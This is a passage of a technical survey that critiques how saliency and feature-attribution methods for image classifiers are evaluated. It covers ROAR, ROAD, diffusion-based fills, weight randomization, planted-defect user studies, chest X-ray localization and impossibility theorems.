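ROAD's fill does not solve this problem and may add to it. On CIFAR-10, directly neighboring pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so interpolation restores an isolated missing pixel quite accurately, but it can't restore the middle of a large hole. ROAD therefore removes more information when a map selects a compact region than when it selects scattered pixels. This also weakens the safeguard that Kim and colleagues chose for their smoother version of Integrated Gradients, because a good ROAD score can still come partly from smoothness.

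### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to delete whole objects, so the test's bias toward compact holes could explain much of their success. On CUB-200 with 90 percent of the pixels removed, the rectangle lowered accuracy by 57 points more than random pixels did. On ImageNet, the gap between random scores and SmoothGrad-Squared with the gradient was 52 points.

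Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of each method's maps, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and is low for blurry maps. If half the pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel image are missing at random, about 50,000 pairs of neighbors consist of one missing and one intact pixel. If the left half is missing, there are only 224 such pairs. Across methods, including SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, total variation accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal fraction. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores.

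Compactness might also explain why squaring and averaging helped so much more together than separately. If neighboring pixels have gradients of similar size but different signs, ranking them by signed average produces a speckled mask. Squaring a single map removes the signs but leaves the sizes erratic. Suppose a pixel's gradient is normally distributed around zero across noisy copies of the image. The standard deviation is then 141 percent of the mean for one squared gradient, but 37 percent for an average of 15. The average therefore varies more smoothly from pixel to pixel, and its top-scored pixels are more likely to form connected regions. VarGrad would have the same advantage. No one in this dispute has directly tested this conjecture.

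The score probably depends on where the region is as well as on its shape. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared scored highest, a newly trained network still reached 63 percent accuracy on ImageNet. A compact tenth in a random position would often miss the object, so the method seems to put its regions in useful places. But photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a central blob chosen without using the network might do nearly as well.

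SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do not always score best. In Rong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, plain Integrated Gradients did better under ROAR than its SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions. When the removed pixels were filled using ROAD's method and the model was retrained, those two versions ranked last of the four in both removal orders. However, SmoothGrad-Squared applied to Guided Backpropagation was among the best methods under ROAD.

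The evidence on shape doesn't cover the case where the two methods did best. Song and colleagues did not use ImageNet, and their main experiments stopped at 50 percent removal, whereas the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared was largest at 90 percent. A direct test would be to mask each ImageNet picture with the SmoothGrad-Squared mask of another picture from the same class, then retrain the model. The swapped masks would keep the typical shape and leak much of the same class information, but they would no longer depend on the individual picture. If accuracy fell almost as far as with the correct masks, shape and typical position would account for most of SmoothGrad-Squared's success.

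### Other networks and datasets

Rong and colleagues developed ROAD on two image collections with one network for each. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (ECCV 2024), Duan, Li and colleagues compared eight attribution methods more broadly, using six convolutional networks and four collections of photographs: satellite scenes, food, places and ImageNet. Their basic test deleted pixels in both orders, without retraining, and produced 26 rankings of the methods.

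Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. This was true of 2 of 18 comparisons between networks on the same data, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of the 9 between removal orders. The ranking was stable only across different stages of training the same network.

Duan and colleagues then repeated four of the cases with ROAD's fill, using a ResNet-18 on satellite scenes and an Inception-v4 on food, each in both removal orders. Again, no two rankings were strongly correlated. They conclude that ROAD is no more consistent than simple deletion across networks and datasets.

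Four cases are a small sample, and the standard is demanding enough that the correlations of 0.61 and 0.58 that Rong and colleagues reported as a major improvement would also fall short of it. Disagreement between networks isn't necessarily a fault of the test, because an attribution method may be more faithful to one network than to another. Disagreement between removal orders on the same network is more troubling, though Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may be undesirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Still, the study shows that a ROAD ranking from one network and dataset is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

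Duan and colleagues combined all 26 to get a single ranking. Gradient times input came first, Integrated Gradients second and DeconvNet last. They expect the biases of deletion to cancel out over enough varied cases. This works for biases that differ from case to case, but not for a bias that all the cases share, such as a preference for compact masks.

### Replacing deletion with a diffusion model

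Two newer tests use diffusion models, which generate realistic pictures by removing noise step by step. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) avoid the removal mask in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, first presented at a workshop in 2023. They object that ROAR deletes each pixel completely or not at all. If two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, a map with the scores (1, 2) matches this difference better than one with (2, 1). But a network can tell the images apart until both pixels are deleted, so ROAR scores the two maps equally.

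GOAR subtracts the whole attribution map from the image, a little more at each step. A diffusion model then removes unnatural patterns, and a new network trains on the cleaned images. The score is the number of images that at least one retrained network has misclassified so far. On artificial data with 64 features, Park and colleagues mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD each gave the same result at every noise level, while GOAR gave better scores to the less noisy directions.

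The diffusion step is essential. Without it, the subtraction left behind patterns that revealed the class, even though there was no mask. The retrained networks learned these patterns, and every attribution method did worse than random scores. The cleaning takes three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10 and may miss patterns that vary slowly across the image.

Subtracting a map from an image also treats the scores as a direction in which to move the image. This suits the gradient, which is such a direction, better than Integrated Gradients, whose scores are contributions to the output. Subtracting the map may partly explain why the gradient and SmoothGrad did best across Park and colleagues' datasets. The researchers accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the goal is to rank them.

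*Faithfulness under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) keeps the removal mask but fills the holes with a diffusion model. Its test, FUD, deletes the lowest-scored pixels first and records how confident the original network remains. A high score means that the remaining pixels are enough to support the prediction. Because the diffusion model might paint a new cat into the hole in a cat picture, FUD also steers the fill away from anything that would raise the network's confidence in the class during the last 5 percent of the diffusion steps.

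For a network, FUD's filled images are slightly closer to ordinary images than ROAD's are. Zhu and colleagues measured this with a detector of unusual images, which scores 0.5 if it is guessing and 1 if it detects them perfectly. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.897 for the usual deletion and insertion tests, 0.712 for ROAD and 0.686 for FUD. The gap between ROAD and FUD was larger on a vision transformer, where ROAD scored 0.758 and FUD 0.645. FUD takes about four seconds per image with the settings they used.

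Cai and colleagues criticize generative fills in general because the experimenter loses precise control over what the test removes. In FUD's results, for example, the filled pictures had a structural similarity of 0.948 to the originals after Integrated Gradients had selected half the pixels for removal. The diffusion model had used the remaining pixels to restore most of what the test was supposed to delete, though Zhu and colleagues count the high similarity as a success because the pictures are realistic. Scattered pixels should be easier to reconstruct than a single compact patch, so FUD might favor speckled maps, whereas ROAR favors blurry ones. Zhu and colleagues did not test how the shape of the mask or blurring the map affects the score.

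## What a pass says about usefulness

A method can pass all four tests and still explain nothing. A hypothetical example is a variant of the earlier program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator. The new program computes its seed from the image's number in the dataset and the network's weight matrices, but not the biases. It then marks a rectangle at a random position in the image as the most important region. It ranks the remaining pixels using progressively larger rectangles around the first, so an experimenter can delete any share of the pixels.

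| Test | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomization | The weight matrices | The rectangle jumps elsewhere: pass |
| Label randomization | The weight matrices, through retraining | The rectangle jumps elsewhere: pass |
| Input invariance | Only the pixel values and the biases, which the program ignores | The rectangle stays put: pass |
| ROAR | Each picture loses one compact block | Accuracy should fall far below that for random pixels: pass |

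The program should easily pass the weight randomization test. If the rectangles are squares that cover a tenth of a square picture, the maps before and after randomization have an average rank correlation of about 0.06. The program should also do well on ROAR, because removing random rectangles lowered accuracy far more than removing random pixels in Song and colleagues' experiments.

The program would fail stricter checks. Its map for the trained network would not stand out from its maps for random networks. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, would move the rectangle because it changes the weight matrices, even though the network's outputs stay the same. The program would also find a fault in a network only by luck. Real methods need the same scrutiny, and several groups have checked whether the methods that pass the earlier tests are more useful than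 those that fail.

### Planted defects

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* examines whether 15 attribution methods reveal known defects in trained networks. One network was trained to tell birds from dogs on pictures in which every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and when given pictures of only sky or bamboo, it chose the matching class 97 percent of the time.

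A faithful map should therefore highlight the background. The researchers used SSIM to compare each map with two masks. The first mask gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The second is the first multiplied by the method's own map of the background without the animal.

| Method | Weight randomization | Similarity to first mask | Similarity to second mask |
|---|---|---|---|
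| Gradient | Did better | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | Did better | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | Did better | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | Did better | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Did worse | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| A preset combination of LRP rules | Did worse | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| PatternAttribution | Did worse | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The randomization results hardly predict the other results. Guided Backpropagation did almost as well as the gradient, and the LRP preset did better. VarGrad came near the bottom with one mask and first with a second, so the choice of mask matters more than the difference between most methods. The second mask is also too lenient, because an edge detector would draw the same bamboo with or without the dog and would probably still score well without any access to the network.

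The researchers also tested wrong labels as a defect. They flipped 10 percent of the training labels and compared the maps of a mislabeled picture from two networks, one trained with the right label for it and one with the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, including the gradient and SmoothGrad, whose maps had changed clearly in the 2018 test with fully shuffled labels. A method that passes the shuffled-label test may therefore fail to reveal that a tenth of the labels are wrong.

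The earlier test results were a better guide when the task resembled the test. The researchers showed pictures of clothing to a network trained on clothing and to one trained on handwritten digits. The rank correlation between the two networks' maps was about zero for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, but 0.51 for Guided Backpropagation. It was also 0.37 for VarGrad, although VarGrad had done well on weight randomization. By SSIM, the maps were fairly similar for most methods (0.70 for the gradient). Someone comparing them by eye could easily miss that one came from the wrong network.

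### Would people reject the faulty network?

The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 percent of them had experience with machine learning. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for sale. The study covered only the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which the researchers had picked from the methods that did better on the randomization tests.

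In one condition, the network had learned to recognize each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles. The table shows the average ratings.

| Maps shown | Normal network | Network that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one. The study concludes that participants failed to identify defective models from attributions. That conclusion seems too strong for the gradient and SmoothGrad, whose users rated the faulty network more than a point and a half lower than the normal one. Most participants also said that the faulty network's maps did not highlight what they expected. But the study had no group that judged the network without maps, and some participants may have spotted the fault from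 the images themselves, in which every beagle stood in a canyon.

Participants firmly rejected networks with shuffled training labels or a randomized top layer because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the attribution maps. Checking the predictions is a sensible way to judge a dog classifier, but it doesn't help when the user can't recognize a wrong prediction.

### Defects that nobody suspects

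In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew that the background was the problem, but a developer usually doesn't. So Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what someone can learn from the maps without already suspecting a problem like this. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

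They first tested whether each network relied on a signal by adding the signal to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the signal. They counted a network as faulty if its prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every signal and class.

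The table shows the SSIM results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the network had to estimate the age group of the patient.

| Comparison | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
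| Faulty against normal network, tagged image | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty against normal network, image without tag | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation, the best-known method to fail the weight randomization test, did best at marking a tag that the network used. It also marked the tag when the network did not use it. A method that partly reconstructs its input would be expected to do this, since a tag has sharp edges.

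The gap between the first two rows is more informative than either row alone because it measures how much better a map matches the tag when the network relies on the tag. For hand X-rays, the gap is 0.09 for the gradient, 0.13 for SmoothGrad, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation has the largest gap on knees and dogs, at 0.13 and 0.07. The gradient's gap on dogs is −0.05, so its maps matched the tag better when the network did not use it. On the third row's measure, Guided Backpropagation is the worst method on all three datasets. These results don't support the idea that passing the weight test predicts success at this task, nor do they show that Guided Backpropagation is a good method.

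The last row represents a developer who suspects nothing and looks only at ordinary pictures. Low similarity there is only mildly encouraging, because it means that the maps of the two networks differ, and a developer has only one of the networks. That network's map of an untagged hand can't reveal a tag. The blurred background was harder still, and all four methods struggled with it even when the blur was present.

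Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people for the 2022 paper, and told only some of them about possible false signals. Participants who saw just the predictions gave the faulty dog classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5. SmoothGrad maps lowered this to 3, whether or not participants knew about the signals. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the signals and used TCAV, which measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept the user defined in advance.

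*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes an evaluation that applies to every type of explanation and argues that some explanations may effectively detect unknown false signals. The two positions are compatible if a careful statistical comparison can find a difference that a person looking at a few maps would miss.

### Chest X-rays

Doctors use attribution maps for a more specific purpose, to locate disease in a scan. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia. They trained Inception v3 to detect each disease and compared its maps with regions experts had marked.

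They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the top-scored pixels cover the marked region and little else. As a simple control, they averaged the marked regions of all training and validation images into one fixed mask, which doesn't depend on the patient or the network. They also trained separate networks directly on the marked regions.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
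|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which combines scores over whole regions of the image, was the only method that located disease better than the average mask, but it failed the weight randomization test on both collections. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed the test on both, but they were no better than the average mask for pneumothorax and scored below it for pneumonia.

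The test was of some use here. For pneumothorax, the other four methods that failed it (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and its smoothed version) were all significantly worse than the average mask, while the three methods that passed at least matched the mask.

Surprisingly, Guided Backpropagation passed and the gradient failed. The pass mark probably explains part of this. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps before and after full randomization were less similar to each other than its maps of two different patients. All chest X-rays show ribs and lungs in roughly the same places, so a method that reproduces its input produces similar maps for different patients, which makes its pass mark lenient. The result also depends on the last step of the cascade, when the lowest layers are random too, and Guided Backpropagation's maps do change at that step.

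Arun and colleagues also checked whether maps from the trained network located the disease better than maps from a network with random weights, which is more informative than the pass mark. XRAI's maps did so on both collections, so training had clearly improved them even though they failed on SSIM. For pneumonia, Guided Backpropagation passed the randomization test, so its maps depended on the weights, but training did not make them significantly better at locating the disease. SmoothGrad's maps located pneumonia better with random weights than with trained ones.

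A low score on this test, as on any test of location, may be due to the network rather than the attribution method. This hardly matters for the practical question of where the disease is, for which Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained for localization.

Results on three-dimensional scans are similar. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) had a radiologist with five years of experience rate 150 maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which method had produced them. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 test. The radiologist found that 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan and none pointed to the core of the lesion. This was one person's judgment, in a paper that promotes a competing approach, but zero in 150 is a poor result even allowing for that.

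### What the scores can't tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods can't reliably answer certain questions about what a model would do if one feature changed, whatever tests the methods have passed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer may want to know whether the prediction depends on a watermark.

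The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For completeness, the output is averaged over the reference inputs if there are several. Linearity means that when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

A one-feature example contains the main idea. Take the input $x = 1$, the reference input 0 and two models:

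$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \leq 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the reference input and 1 at $x = 1$, so completeness forces the score to be 1 for both. But raising the feature slightly increases model A's output and lowers model B's. A user who sees only the score can't tell which model it describes. The gradient distinguishes them because it is 1 for model A and −2 for model B.

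For the general result, fix an input, a feature $j$ and an interval around its current value $x_j$. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be any two ways in which the output could depend on the feature inside this interval, such as rising and falling. There are two assumptions:

- Feature $j$ can take values beyond both ends of the interval, and the reference inputs have a positive probability of falling in this outer range.
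- The set of possible models is rich enough. For both $g_0$ and $g_1$, it must include every model that follows this behavior inside the interval, whatever the other features are, and continues outside as a continuous function made of two linear pieces.

Large enough ReLU networks meet the second assumption if $g_0$ and $g_1$ are themselves piecewise linear. Now suppose that a user looks at the scores and guesses whether the model follows $g_0$ or $g_1$. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct guess over all models that follow $g_0$, and the sensitivity the lowest over all models that follow $g_1$. Then for every complete and linear method and every rule for guessing,

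$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A coin flip achieves a sum of exactly 1, so in the worst case the scores are no more useful than a coin flip. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, and it doesn't show that the worst case is common among trained networks. Sarpong and Commey summarize it too broadly, as saying that no attribution method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones.

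Bilodeau and colleagues address the second gap with a proof and an experiment. They prove that for a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the score's sign differs from the slope's sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. For the experiment, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

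SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The gradient had also done better than Integrated Gradients in the 2018 tests, so the tabular results agree with those tests. But the gradient more likely did well because the questions concerned small changes, which a gradient measures.

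*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions of one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Noise from the training run

A map passes the weight randomization test if it changes when the network's weights are randomized. But the trained weights depend on the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples, as well as on the data.

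For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 from different random weights on ten ImageNet classes. The copies had similar accuracies, between 87.4 and 89.1 percent, but their gradient maps for the same picture often looked different. For one picture of a golf ball, the highlighted areas hardly overlapped.

To measure this, let $\mu$ be the average map over all the copies and $\sigma$ the standard deviation at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

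$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

A value below 1 means that the part of the map that varies between copies is larger than the part they share.

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

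The maps from two separately trained copies of a network have an expected cosine similarity of about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2)$, which is 0.26 for the gradient on ResNet-18. Roughly three quarters of the gradient map's squared norm is therefore specific to one training run. When randomizing the weights changes the map completely, most of what disappears is this run-specific part. A map can therefore pass the randomization test easily even if it shares little with the map from another, equally accurate network.

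Grad-CAM looks far better, but part of its lead may come from the measure. Its maps normally have no negative scores, so the scores can't cancel in the average. Even the absolute values of random, normally distributed numbers have a ratio of 1.32. Grad-CAM exceeds this on all three networks, though only barely on VGG-19.

When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy the same starting weights, the ratio for the gradient rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training examples also contributes to the noise.

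Whether this variation is noise depends on what the user wants to know. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different parts of a picture, and a faithful map should then differ between them. A developer debugging a particular network needs the run-specific part. A scientist who trains a network to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a tumor's growth needs patterns that recur across training runs, because a pattern that disappears with the next run isn't evidence about tumors. For that purpose, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many networks. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks would raise the gradient's ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2.

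Neither the stability of maps across training runs nor their sensitivity to the weights is informative without the other. Requiring stability alone could favor a method that ignores the weights, since its maps would be perfectly stable. On the chest X-rays, XRAI had the most similar maps across two training runs but failed the weight test, while SmoothGrad had the least similar maps.

### The case for cheap tests

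The earlier tests are still useful. Weight randomization takes little compute, and a failure can reveal an important problem that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, a hospital could generate a few extra maps and learn that its maps look the same for a trained and an untrained network. The test also catches programming errors, and the developers of the weather toolkit GeoXplain used it for this purpose.

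Screening matters most when the next step takes a lot of work. Asking 54 people to judge 15 methods under five conditions each would be impractical, so *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* used the randomization results to reduce the number of methods before recruiting participants.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of candidate methods are useful for some task, and that all of these pass the screen, along with 60 percent of the useless ones. A failure then rules a method out, while a pass raises the probability that it is useful only from 20 to 29 percent. The screen removes about a third of the candidates with little effort, but most of the methods that pass are still useless.

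This argument's weak point is its assumption that every useful method passes. XRAI failed but was still the best at finding disease. Passing a test is necessary for particular claims, such as that a map shows what the upper layers have learned, and a method can be useful without supporting that claim. An SSIM threshold can also fail a method whose maps depend on training, as happened with XRAI. A failure is therefore a strong reason to investigate a method, but a reason to reject it only if the task needs the property it lacks.

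### A reporting checklist

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They found no standard procedure and no agreement on which measures to use. As a partial remedy, Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey proposes a checklist of ten items that every study with attribution maps should report.

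Three items define the question: the model and the exact output to explain; what counts as a feature and how the map is displayed; and the reference input. Four more describe the method, including what it means for a feature to be absent, the method's mathematical properties, and the size of its approximation error. The last three concern evidence. A study should report at least one of the two randomization tests, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply to its setting.

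The items on the question and the method are the most valuable part, because many disputes about attribution come from unstated choices such as the reference input. The items on evidence are easier to satisfy than they look. The random rectangle from the start of this section would pass the randomization test and should do well on ROAR, which counts as a measure of faithfulness. It would also get a perfect score of zero on one accepted measure of stability, the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly, because its position doesn't depend on the pixels.

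The checklist also allows vague reporting. In one of its two worked examples, for Integrated Gradients on photographs, the entry for the randomization test records only that the method passed. But the result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores, as the 2018 dispute showed. A useful entry would name the similarity measure and give its value, along with the value for two random networks. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an established standard.

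### What different users can conclude

A patient, a loan applicant or a doctor without training in machine learning can conclude very little from a pass. A pass makes it less likely that the attribution map only depicts the input. It doesn't establish that the highlighted region was the reason for the prediction, that changing it would change the prediction, or that the network is sound.

A passing grade may also increase the risk that such users trust a wrong prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when an explanation comes with it, often without examining the explanation. Even if a map looks sensible, both the method and the network may be wrong. It is safer to ask for evidence about the predictions themselves, such as the network's accuracy on similar patients at other hospitals.

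An expert investigator can use a pass to decide which maps are worth looking at, and then use those maps to form hypotheses. If the maps for several X-rays highlight a hospital tag, the next step is to test directly whether the network relies on the tag. For a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) recommend computing maps for images that contain the signal and for the class associated with it. Because maps often highlight a tag that the network ignores, the investigator should also add the tag to other images, remove it from the images that have it, and record whether the predictions change.

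Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such trials are enough. Suppose that the model's output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and that the investigator wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ when the feature changes by up to $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen changes, their test never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

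For $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and changes of up to 0.05, five trials give a probability of 92 percent. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for the ten pixels of a small watermark. That is still practical for a network that classifies thousands of images per second, but the approach can't be used to search a whole photograph. The investigator must first suspect particular features, and the most realistic use of an attribution map is to suggest them.

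An investigator with access to the training data can go further and train a copy of the network to have the defect they fear, such as reliance on a hospital tag. If the maps highlight the tag for this copy but not for a network that ignores it, they have passed a test on the actual task.
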